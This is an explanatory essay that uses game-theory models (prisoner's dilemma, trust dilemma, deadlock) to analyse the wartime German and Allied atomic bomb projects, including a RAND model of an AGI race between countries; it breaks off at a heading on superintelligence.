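# The German and American atomic bomb race as a problem in game theory

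## The two bomb projects and the basic ideas of game theory

During the Second World War, two sides worked in secret to turn a discovery in nuclear physics into a bomb. Germany began in April 1939. Britain and the United States began separately and later pooled their work in the Manhattan Project, which produced the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Germany never built a working reactor. Historians often call the contest a race. More exactly, it was a technology race, a contest to be first to develop a new capability rather than to build more of an existing weapon.

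Each side's reasons for building a bomb depended on what it expected the other to do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions in which the result for each party depends on the choices of all of them. It offers several models of a race, which differ on whether the two sides could have gained from restraint and whether better knowledge of the rival would have changed what either side did. Choosing among these models requires a little physics, an outline of what each project did and when, and a few definitions.

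### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and scientists call the variants isotopes. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history from the US Department of Energy (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), over 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, with 143.

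In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. A nucleus that splits also releases a few neutrons. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction that can grow exponentially. If every fission causes two more, a single fission becomes about 10²⁴ after eighty doublings, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. A bomb uses this uncontrolled growth, while a reactor holds the reaction steady to produce heat.

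Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to keep quiet about the neutrons released by fission, and failed. By 22 April 1939 the group had published measurements in *Nature* showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Physicists in all the major powers could therefore start from the same public facts, and each could guess that the others had read the same papers.

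A bomb needs a chain reaction that runs on fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows itself apart before much of it has split. It also needs a critical mass, meaning enough material in one place for the reaction to sustain itself. Uranium-238 cannot sustain such a reaction in any quantity, so the builders had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

One route to a bomb used uranium-235. It is chemically identical to uranium-238, so chemical processes cannot separate the two, and physical methods must rely on a slight difference in mass. A mass spectrometer sorts charged particles by bending their paths in a magnetic field. According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), separating a single gram this way in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years. The Americans overcame this by building on an enormous scale. One plant pushed uranium gas through cascades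 of porous barriers, and another was full of magnets. Isotope separation took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, on Ord's figures. The bomb itself was fairly simple, a gun barrel that fired one piece of uranium-235 into another.

The other candidate was plutonium, which the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his group first identified in February 1941. In a reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei capture a neutron and decay, by way of the element neptunium, into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 fissions more readily than uranium-235, and chemists can separate it from the surrounding uranium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), to slow the neutrons and so make further fission more likely. The last step, designing the bomb, was the hardest. Impurities make plutonium react too early in a gun-type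 bomb, so the designers had to squeeze a ball of it from all sides with shaped explosives, a method they called implosion. Even so, Ord reckons that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

The plutonium route also makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. Reactors can power ships or cities, and according to Ord, all five great powers in the war began work on them before they knew that a reactor would make bomb material. A government that heard of reactor experiments abroad therefore learned rather little about whether anyone there meant to build a bomb.

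### The two projects side by side

| Date | Allied side | German side |
|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | | Secret expert meeting on fission |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard's help | |
| September 1939 | | Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, takes over uranium research |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls send a memorandum on a uranium-235 bomb to the British government | |
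| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible | |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves a faster research effort | |
| December 1941 | Washington reorganises and expands the work | The Army decides to cut its funding and give up control |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of a bomb | |
| First half of 1942 | | The Army withdraws; in June physicists meet Armaments Minister Albert Speer |
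| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor | |
| Early 1945 | | A reactor at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, falls just short of a self-sustaining reaction |
| July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, succeeds in New Mexico | |

Britain was a full part of the Allied side, and it led the United States on theory until 1941. Frisch and Peierls, both refugees, calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need surprisingly little uranium-235. The MAUD Committee, which the British government set up to examine the idea, estimated the critical mass at about ten kilograms, light enough for existing aircraft to carry, and thought a bomb could be ready in roughly two years. Until then, American scientists had considered only a slow-neutron bomb, which would have fizzled. Ord writes that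 Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the British report away without showing it to the scientists, and that the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Britain lacked the resources for a full programme of its own while fighting for survival. It accepted American leadership, reluctantly according to Gosling, and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

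Roosevelt approved the bomb project in stages, so giving a single date for "the decision to build" would be misleading. In October 1939 he set up a committee, which initially spent $6,000. Two years later he told Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could work and what it would cost, but to go no further than research. In January 1942, with the country at war, he finally returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK". Ord estimates that the American programme spent $15 million in its three years of minor commitment and $1.8 billion in the next three, and that at its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people.

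The German effort stayed small, with a few dozen scientists up to the autumn of 1941, when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, according to the Deutsches Museum in Munich. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, reports that two days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army physicist Erich Schumann told the research institutes that further work required the certainty of an application in the foreseeable future. A conference on 16 December 1941 then decided to cut funding and return the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. On the same day, according to Gosling, Vice President Henry Wallace convened the Washington meeting that endorsed the expanded American organisation. The two programmes had therefore been roughly alike in scale for about two years, and they diverged as the Americans began to speed up their work.

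The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* places the end of the German bomb idea later, at the June 1942 session with Speer, where the physicist Werner Heisenberg voiced his scepticism. The Army had made its decision six months earlier, so the session probably confirmed that decision more than it changed German plans. Reactor research continued at a modest level until Allied troops overran it in 1945. Germany surrendered in May of that year, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

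### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more decision-makers, called players. In *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter on security studies, Zagare counts states and even coalitions as players, so long as they act as a coherent unit. Treating Britain and the United States as one player is a simplification, but a tolerable one once they had joined forces. Treating Germany as one player is harder to justify, because after 1942 its institute directors largely set their own research agendas.

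Suppose that each side has just two choices, to build the bomb or to hold back. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Germany holds back | Germany builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies hold back** | Neither side has a bomb | Germany alone gets the bomb |
| **Allies build** | The Allies alone get the bomb | Both sides race |

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. The numbers often only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the size of the gaps between them has no meaning. Theorists also assume that players are rational, meaning only that they have goals and choose what they expect to serve them. Zagare points out that such a player may still be woefully misinformed. An Allied government acting on a false picture of the German project could be rational by this standard.

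The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the conventional letters for the four payoffs. T (temptation) is a player's payoff from building alone, R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back, P (punishment) is the payoff when both build, and S (sucker) is the payoff from holding back while the other builds. Which game they are playing depends on how each player ranks these payoffs.

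In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff order is T > R > P > S. In a trust dilemma, often called a stag hunt or an assurance game, it is R > T > P > S. The next table gives numerical payoffs for both games, following Zagare for the prisoner's dilemma and an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture for the stag hunt. The Allied payoff comes first in each pair.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
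| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Allies hold back, Germany builds | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Allies build, Germany holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both build | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Germany holds back, the Allies get a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If Germany builds, the Allies get 1 by holding back and 2 by building. Building is therefore a dominant strategy for the Allies, meaning that it is their best choice whatever Germany does. The same is true for Germany, so both sides build and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, because a side that stopped building by itself would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 3 to 4 by building.

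In the trust dilemma neither choice is dominant. The Allies do best to hold back if Germany holds back (4 against 3) and to build if Germany builds (2 against 1). There are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the payoffs measure strength of preference as well as rank, we can calculate how much trust restraint requires. If the Allies assign probability *p* to Germany holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so they should hold back only if *p* is above one half. If facing a German bomb without one of their own would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. A government that sincerely prefers a world without the bomb may therefore still build one if it sees more than about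 an 8 per cent chance that its rival will.

Intelligence about the enemy therefore matters much more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the Allies would choose to build the bomb whatever a well-placed spy in Berlin reported, while in a trust dilemma the spy's report could decide their choice.

The other two games are deadlock and chicken. In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so each side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Building is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement to hold back would offer no shared gain. In chicken the order is T > R > S > P, so a mutual race is the worst outcome for both sides, and each wants to build only if the other does not. Chicken fits the wartime case poorly, at least on grounds of expense. According to Ord, the whole American programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war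 spending, which is a small loss compared with being the only side without the weapon.

Each of these three alternatives differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap of neighbouring outcomes in a government's ranking. If the government prefers a world without the bomb to having a monopoly of it, the game is a trust dilemma. If it prefers a race to a world in which neither side builds, the game is deadlock. If it would rather go without the bomb while its rival builds than take part in a race, the game is chicken. Conduct alone does not show which game is being played, because two sides that both build may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a trust dilemma in which they do not trust each other.

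The two players also do not have to rank the outcomes the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which building is dominant for only one of them. The other would hold back if its rival did, but it knows the rival's ranking, foresees that the rival will build, and builds as well. Both again end up worse off than if neither had built. This version is perhaps closer than the symmetrical table to how many Allied scientists saw their position in 1939, except that they had to guess at the German ranking.

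A two-by-two table captures the secrecy of the two projects because, as Zagare notes, choosing simultaneously amounts to choosing without knowing the other side's choice. It also captures the lack of any authority that could hold enemies to an agreement. But it reduces the decision to two options, whereas the governments of 1939 to 1942 had to decide how much to spend on something that might prove impossible. Ord compares their position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins.

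The people who built the bomb did not think in these terms. Game theory as a discipline dates from a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann visited the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1943, but he went to help with implosion. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation that recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, added the story of the two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection, the counterpart of always building. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that this was not evidence about a game played only once. His objection is relevant to the bomb because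 a race to be first offers few later rounds in which to reward restraint or punish a breach. Still, the game theory framing is retrospective. Any payoffs that a theorist assigns to Roosevelt or to the German Army are reconstructed from letters, minutes and memoirs, and can be disputed on that basis.

There are four competing views of the race. The first, which Szilard and other refugee scientists urged in 1939, is that a country must race if its rival might build a bomb. The second is that both sides could gain by holding back, provided that each could trust or check the other. The third is that it is better to stop the rival's project, as the Allies tried to do when they sabotaged the heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. The fourth is that there was no race to win, and that a government should find out whether its rival is trying to build a bomb before it starts racing to build one.

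## The view that a rival's bomb leaves no choice but to race

Refugee physicists made the case for an atomic bomb to the American and British governments before either had a serious programme, though they knew almost nothing about German work. They based their argument on what Germany could do and on the position a country without a bomb would be in once Germany had one.

### The scientists' case, 1939 to 1941

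*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), which Szilard helped to draft, is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium looked almost certain in the immediate future, but that a bomb was "much less certain". He thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, though one carried into a port by boat could destroy the port and some of the country around it. He asked only for a trusted go-between, and did not propose building a bomb. The go-between would keep government departments informed, find money for experiments that had outgrown university budgets, and secure uranium ore, of which the United States had only poor deposits.

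Einstein's letter mentions Germany only in its last paragraph. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this was because the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, von Weizsäcker, was attached to the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating some of the American uranium work. This is thin evidence of a bomb project, since it shows only an interest in uranium and a family link between the laboratory and the government. The suspicion was still sound, because the secret expert meeting had taken place in April and Army Ordnance took over the research in September, before the letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October. But Einstein recommended "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", so he was asking the President only to keep open the option of racing.

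Seven months later, two other refugees went much further. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) urged the British government to start producing a bomb at once, even if it never meant to attack with it. They disclaimed any competence in strategy, but their argument was strategic. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, but the theoretical data were all in print, so Germany might well be developing it. They argued that no material or structure could withstand the bomb and that Britain had no effective shelters for the population at large. They wrote, "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Separating the uranium would take several months even in the best case, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have the weapon.

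Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because wind would spread the radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians. They wanted it as a deterrent. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes their counter-threat as an anticipation of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dares strike because the other could destroy it in reply.

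The memorandum also had a technical half, which a later reprint, Frisch and Peierls, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, includes with a correction from March 1994. It put the critical mass at about 600 grams. The true figure was about thirty times higher, because the two men had overestimated by a factor of about three how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and that error is cubed in calculating the critical mass. They imagined a plant of 100,000 separating tubes yielding 100 grams a day. At that rate, their own critical mass would take six days to produce and the corrected one about half a year. The tubes would not have worked in any case, because they relied on thermal diffusion, which, as Ord notes, could not bring uranium up to weapons grade.

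Frisch and Peierls told the government that a German plant could be too small to attract attention, so it would be hard to find out what Germany was doing. With their slip corrected, the plant would have been enormous, and waiting for evidence was less hopeless than they supposed. But a country that started late would also have needed years to catch up instead of months, which made waiting more dangerous. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

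By 1941 official committees were making the case more broadly. The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief" but ended by recommending the work for the highest priority. It added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a decisive weapon. It allowed one exception, complete disarmament, which it considered unlikely.

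In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who chaired a review for the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the United States must not risk letting an enemy be the first to put fission to military use. He had in mind a struggle that might last a decade or more, in which the leader's advantage would grow as fission found more uses. By November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission bombs might determine military superiority within a few years. Neither American report's recommendation depended on evidence of a German project.

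### The case as a dominance argument

Put formally, the claim that there is no choice but to race needs three premises.

1. If Germany builds a bomb, the Allies do better to build one than not.
2. If Germany does not build a bomb, the Allies still do better to build one than not.
3. Nothing the Allies choose affects what Germany chooses.

If all three are true, building is a dominant strategy.

The case for the first premise is that there was no defence against the bomb and that a counter-threat would work. Frisch and Peierls conceded in the technical half of their memorandum that deep cellars or tunnels might give some safety from the radiation if clean air could reach them, but a country could not fight a war while sheltering there. The counter-threat is more doubtful, because it deters only a government that knows about it and still has something to lose, and a leadership facing total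 defeat might not. Even so, a small chance of deterring Germany is better than none, and a country with its own bomb could also use it in reply. The premise looks secure if the only options are to build or to hold back, but it does not address the option of bombing or sabotaging the German plant.

Advocates differ over the second premise. People often state it in a weaker form, that if Germany is not building, the Allies lose little by building anyway. This does not establish dominance, because a choice that is even slightly worse in one of the two cases is not best in both. It supports building as insurance, with the Allies accepting a small loss if Germany holds back in order to avoid a catastrophe if Germany builds. With the payoffs given earlier for a trust dilemma in which facing a German bomb unarmed counts as −10, building is right whenever the chance of a German bomb exceeds about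 8 per cent. Someone who thought a German project "quite conceivable", as Frisch and Peierls did, would easily put the chance above that. Good evidence that Germany was not building would remove the reason for insurance but would not affect a dominance argument.

Einstein seems to have held the insurance version. Silver quotes him telling *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to make one. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* gives the same account of both Einstein and Szilard, who saw the project's only purpose as preventing a Nazi conquest with nuclear weapons. Both men had come to regret the bomb, or at least its use, by the time they made these statements, which may have colored their accounts. But the statements fit the 1939 letter, which gives Germany as a reason for urgency and doesn't mention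 any advantage from an American monopoly. The MAUD Committee, by contrast, asserted the second premise outright, arguing that a bomb would be worth having whatever happened to Germany because other nations would want one too.

The early estimates suggested that the Allies would lose very little by racing. Frisch and Peierls wrote that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive", and the MAUD Committee priced a plant that would make three bombs a month at about £5 million. Compton's committee doubted that it could get a usable chain reaction for much less than $2 million, but added that much of the money would buy materials that kept their market value, and that most of the physicists involved were not suited to important posts in other defence work. In November 1941 the Academy raised the estimate to between $50 million and $100 million for separating the isotopes and about $30 million for the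 rest. All of these figures were far too low. The Americans spent $1.8 billion in the project's last three years, at least thirteen times what the Academy had expected, though that sum also paid for the plutonium route. The whole programme still cost only about nine days of war spending, so the Allies' potential loss was small despite the forecasting errors, at least for the United States.

Frisch and Peierls gave a reason to doubt the third premise. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet seen the point about separated uranium, and they urged strict secrecy because any rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". If Allied work could start German work, building might no longer be the Allies' better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma table given earlier, building against a Germany that holds back is worth 4 to the Allies, mutual restraint 3 and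 a mutual race 2. If Germany would hold back when left alone but Allied building would provoke it with probability *r*, building is worth 4(1 − *r*) + 2*r*, which is less than 3 when *r* is above one half. The premise therefore depends on secrecy. But Frisch and Peierls also wanted the bomb as a deterrent, and it could not deter Germany unless Germany knew about it, so the bomb would have had to be secret during construction and public once finished.

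### Which game the two sides were playing

Even if building the bomb was the dominant strategy for both sides, the game may have been deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each government's worst outcome was surely to face the other's bomb without one of its own, and its best was presumably to have the only bomb. The game was a prisoner's dilemma if each preferred neither side having the bomb to both having it, and deadlock if each preferred the reverse. *Other Dilemmas*, a Stanford web page on variants of the prisoner's dilemma, gives payoffs for deadlock of 3 for defecting alone, 2 when both defect, 1 when both cooperate and 0 for cooperating alone.

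None of the Allied papers from 1939 to 1941 compares both sides having the bomb with neither having it, so the ranking of those two outcomes has to be inferred from what each side could expect from a war without atomic weapons. The table gives the likely rankings, which are a reconstruction and are more speculative for Germany.

| Whose ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
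| Refugee scientists, 1939–40 | Neither | Allies alone | Both | Germany alone | Trust dilemma |
| Allied government confident of winning without the bomb | Allies alone | Neither | Both | Germany alone | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Allied government that fears defeat without it | Allies alone | Both | Neither | Germany alone | Deadlock |
| German government confident of winning without the bomb | Germany alone | Neither | Both | Allies alone | Prisoner's dilemma |
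| German government that fears defeat without it | Germany alone | Both | Neither | Allies alone | Deadlock |

A side that is winning with ordinary weapons does not want new ones to change the course of the war. A side that is losing may welcome them even if its enemy gets them too, because two bombs might force a stalemate, which is better than defeat. Britain could reasonably have taken that view in the summer of 1940, and so could Germany from 1943. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, both governments had to be confident of winning with ordinary weapons at the same time. That is possible, since governments at war are often too optimistic. The most likely period is 1941, when German armies were advancing into the Soviet Union and Britain had survived and could hope for American help. By the time the United States was spending heavily, Germany had more to gain from weapons that could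 change the course of the war.

There is a more general reason to doubt that enemies in a total war are in a prisoner's dilemma. If all that matters is who wins, whatever improves one side's prospects damages the other's by the same amount, so both sides cannot be better off if neither builds the bomb than if both do. They can both gain from restraint only if the race harms them both. In 1940 there were two possible shared losses. The money and skilled labour the race would use were a minor loss for the Americans. The destruction of cities on both sides was potentially a very great loss, and it is the better ground for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma. How much weight it deserves depends on how far each government would have reduced its chances of victory to spare its own cities, which the race papers do not address.

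A government's ranking of the outcomes also depends on its odds of winning the race. Even if both sides build, one can get a bomb before the other. A government that expected to finish first would therefore have seen a mutual race as a probable monopoly, and could have preferred it to mutual restraint for that reason alone. The American government would have had grounds for such confidence from 1942 if it had known how small the German effort was.

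In the mixed case, where one side ranks the outcomes as in deadlock and the other as in a prisoner's dilemma, both still build. An agreement to hold back would help the side with prisoner's dilemma preferences at the other's expense, so that side would have to offer something in return. Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, neither side could have guaranteed that it would keep its promises, a problem that *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) finds among states in general.

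### A model with shared harm

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model that quantifies how large a first-mover advantage must be to drive a race and how large a danger must be to stop one, which a ranking of the outcomes alone does not show. The model is of competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, but its structure is general enough to try on the atomic bomb.

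Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets the technology first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. A small *x* means high decisiveness, because the faster country is then more likely to win. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse or conflict.

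The table gives the expected payoffs for one country, first as formulas and then with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2.

| Outcome | Formula | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 2.6 | −0.4 |

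With a shared harm of 1, racing alone is best, then mutual restraint, then a mutual race, and being left behind is worst. That is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared harm of 4, mutual restraint moves to the top and the order of the rest is unchanged, which makes it a trust dilemma. (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.)

To find where the change comes, subtract the payoff from mutual restraint from the payoff from racing alone. The difference is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The expression (0.5 − *x*) is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by racing against a slower rival, and (*A* − *B*) is what winning is worth. Racing against a rival that holds back therefore pays only if

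(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

In the example the left side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the switch comes at a shared harm of 2.4.

Against a rival that is already racing, racing as well gives 5 instead of 2.6 when *c* is 1, and 2 instead of −0.4 when *c* is 4. The gain is 2.4 in both cases because the rival's haste has already brought the shared harm on both countries. A country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival, however dangerous the technology. This is the most exact statement available of what Frisch and Peierls felt about a German bomb, but it applies only when the rival really is racing.

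When the harm is above the switching point, the decision depends on trust, meaning the probability that the rival holds back. According to the same table, holding back is better than racing if that probability is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With *c* = 4 this threshold is 2.4/4, or 60 per cent, and with *c* = 24 it is 10 per cent. Greater shared harm therefore lowers the trust required, whereas the fear of being left behind raised it to over 90 per cent in the earlier example.

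The result also depends on the other numbers. If speed hardly helps, say *x* = 0.45, the switching point drops from 2.4 to 0.4, and even a harm of 1 is enough for a trust dilemma. In the wartime case, the switching point was probably higher. Abraham and colleagues require *B* to be positive, because a country that comes second can still adopt the technology and profit from it, but coming second to an enemy's atomic bomb offered no such benefit. If *B* is −10 instead of 2, the switching point rises to 0.3 × 20 = 6, and a harm of 4 produces a prisoner's dilemma instead of a trust dilemma.

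On the other hand, a narrow lead might have mattered less than the 1941 committees supposed. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take between one and ten tons of uranium-235. The MAUD Committee's proposed plant would have made a kilogram a day, so it would have needed nearly three years to produce a single ton. On those figures, the first country to build a bomb would not have had a decisive arsenal for some time, and a rival a few months behind could still have caught up. However, the committees based these figures on physical destruction. The MAUD Committee also expected a large effect on morale, and one or two bombs might have been enough for that.

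### Where the German case departs from the model

The model cannot settle whether the wartime race was a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, because it rules out deadlock by assumption. Mutual restraint is better than a mutual race by exactly *c*, which Abraham and colleagues take to be positive. In an appendix they consider a negative *c*, which makes a mutual race the best outcome for both countries, but they dismiss it as implausible for AGI. Assuming a positive *c* is reasonable for a technology whose accidents could harm everyone, but it assumes the answer for a weapon in a war, where a losing government might have been glad for both sides to have it.

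The paper's list of limitations includes several other assumptions that further work could relax: the countries are identical, they have the same information and the same view of the risks, and one of them is certain to succeed. None of these assumptions holds in the German case.

The two sides were plainly unequal. Ord rates Germany's political commitment as moderate as early as 1939, ahead of Britain's, but only the United States ever went beyond that level. If the Allies would win a mutual race four times out of five, then with the same *A* and *B* and a shared harm of 1, the race is worth 7.4 to them and 2.6 to Germany. If restraint would have left the two level at 6, the Allies prefer the race and Germany prefers restraint. They then have no common interest on which to base an agreement, a possibility that the symmetric model leaves out.

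The two sides also held different beliefs. The MAUD Committee thought that its approach would be likely to occur to "any capable physicist", and so to the Germans. According to Ord, the evidence suggests that the German programme never considered a fast-neutron bomb. Capable American physicists had also missed the idea for two years. Frisch and Peierls had allowed for German ignorance in March 1940, so their memorandum was a better guide on this point than the later official report. If the German programme did miss the idea, its leaders were considering a bomb that would not have worked, while the Allies were preparing for a rival who had thought of a workable design.

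A country could race and get nothing, and of the ways history departed from the model, this one most weakens the view that a rival's bomb leaves no choice. In the model somebody always wins, so a country that stops gives its chance to the other. In December 1941 the German Army had to choose between continuing to pay for research that might produce no weapon before the war was over and spending the money on something else. Germany alone bore the cost of continuing. This changes the mathematics, because the shared harm dropped out of the sum only because it was shared. If it is replaced with a private cost *k*, paid only by the country that races, then racing against a racing rival is better only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *k*. With the numbers above and a private cost of 3, a country gets 3.6 by holding back while its rival races and 3 by racing too, so it does better to stay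 out.

If the Army put the chance of a usable bomb in time at 5 per cent, and valued the bomb at 8 on the same scale, the project was worth 0.4, and any private cost above that was a good reason to stop, whatever the Americans were doing. These figures are invented, but the reasoning resembles what Schumann told the institutes about needing the certainty of an early application. Germany's decision to cut back was therefore neither irrational nor an act of restraint. Seven months earlier, Compton's committee had allowed that six months of results might show that a vigorous effort was no longer justified, given the other military demands on physicists. The Americans reviewed the project and continued. They had the resources, and they expected a bomb within three or four years.

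The model also has only two players, and adding more strengthens the case for building. According to Ord, Japan had expanded its programme to about 100 researchers after winning political support in 1941, and the Soviet Union, which had put its work aside when Germany invaded, resumed in 1943 with about 20 scientists. A government concerned only with Germany could have stopped once it was sure that Germany had, but one that reasoned like the MAUD Committee, that no nation would risk being without the weapon, would have had to be sure of every other power as well.

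## The view that both sides could gain by holding back

In a trust dilemma, two sides race although neither wants to, because each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. People who favour restraint think many races to a dangerous technology are trust dilemmas. They also have to explain how two suspicious governments could come to trust each other and, in the bomb's case, how they could do so while at war.

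### The stag hunt between states

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took his model from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag, but any of them can spoil the hunt by running off after a rabbit. Every hunter likes venison better than rabbit, so his reason to leave would be doubt that the others will stay. One man may not understand the plan, or may chase a passing rabbit on impulse, and once somebody voices this worry, the others have more reason to leave first. For states, Jervis equates trapping the stag with disarmament and chasing rabbits with an arms race.

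States also face a problem that hunters do not, called the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. Governments that assume everyone can see their weapons are defensive tend to take a rival's rearmament as proof of aggression.

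Jervis gives an example of how an analysis can make a race look inevitable. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the railway. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis. The Allied papers of 1939 to 1941 have a similar gap. This is a fair criticism of them, since anyone who ignores the outcome in which neither side builds will conclude that they must race, even in a trust dilemma.

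Raising the reward for joint restraint and lowering the gain from cheating both help to keep the hunters at their posts. But Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited matters most. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to take the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions, whereas a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. This fear was central to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, the far more powerful successor to the fission bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

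By this test the wartime bomb was close to the worst case for restraint, and Britain in 1940 was close to the starving hunter. Jervis adds that restraint is easier when defence is stronger than attack and when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. There was no defence against the bomb, and from outside, reactor research for electricity looked much like reactor research for plutonium.

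His practical remedies are inspection and dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check at every step whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not. Governments could have divided a bomb project this way only up to a point, because the last step, from almost enough bomb material to enough, is worth more than all the others together.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

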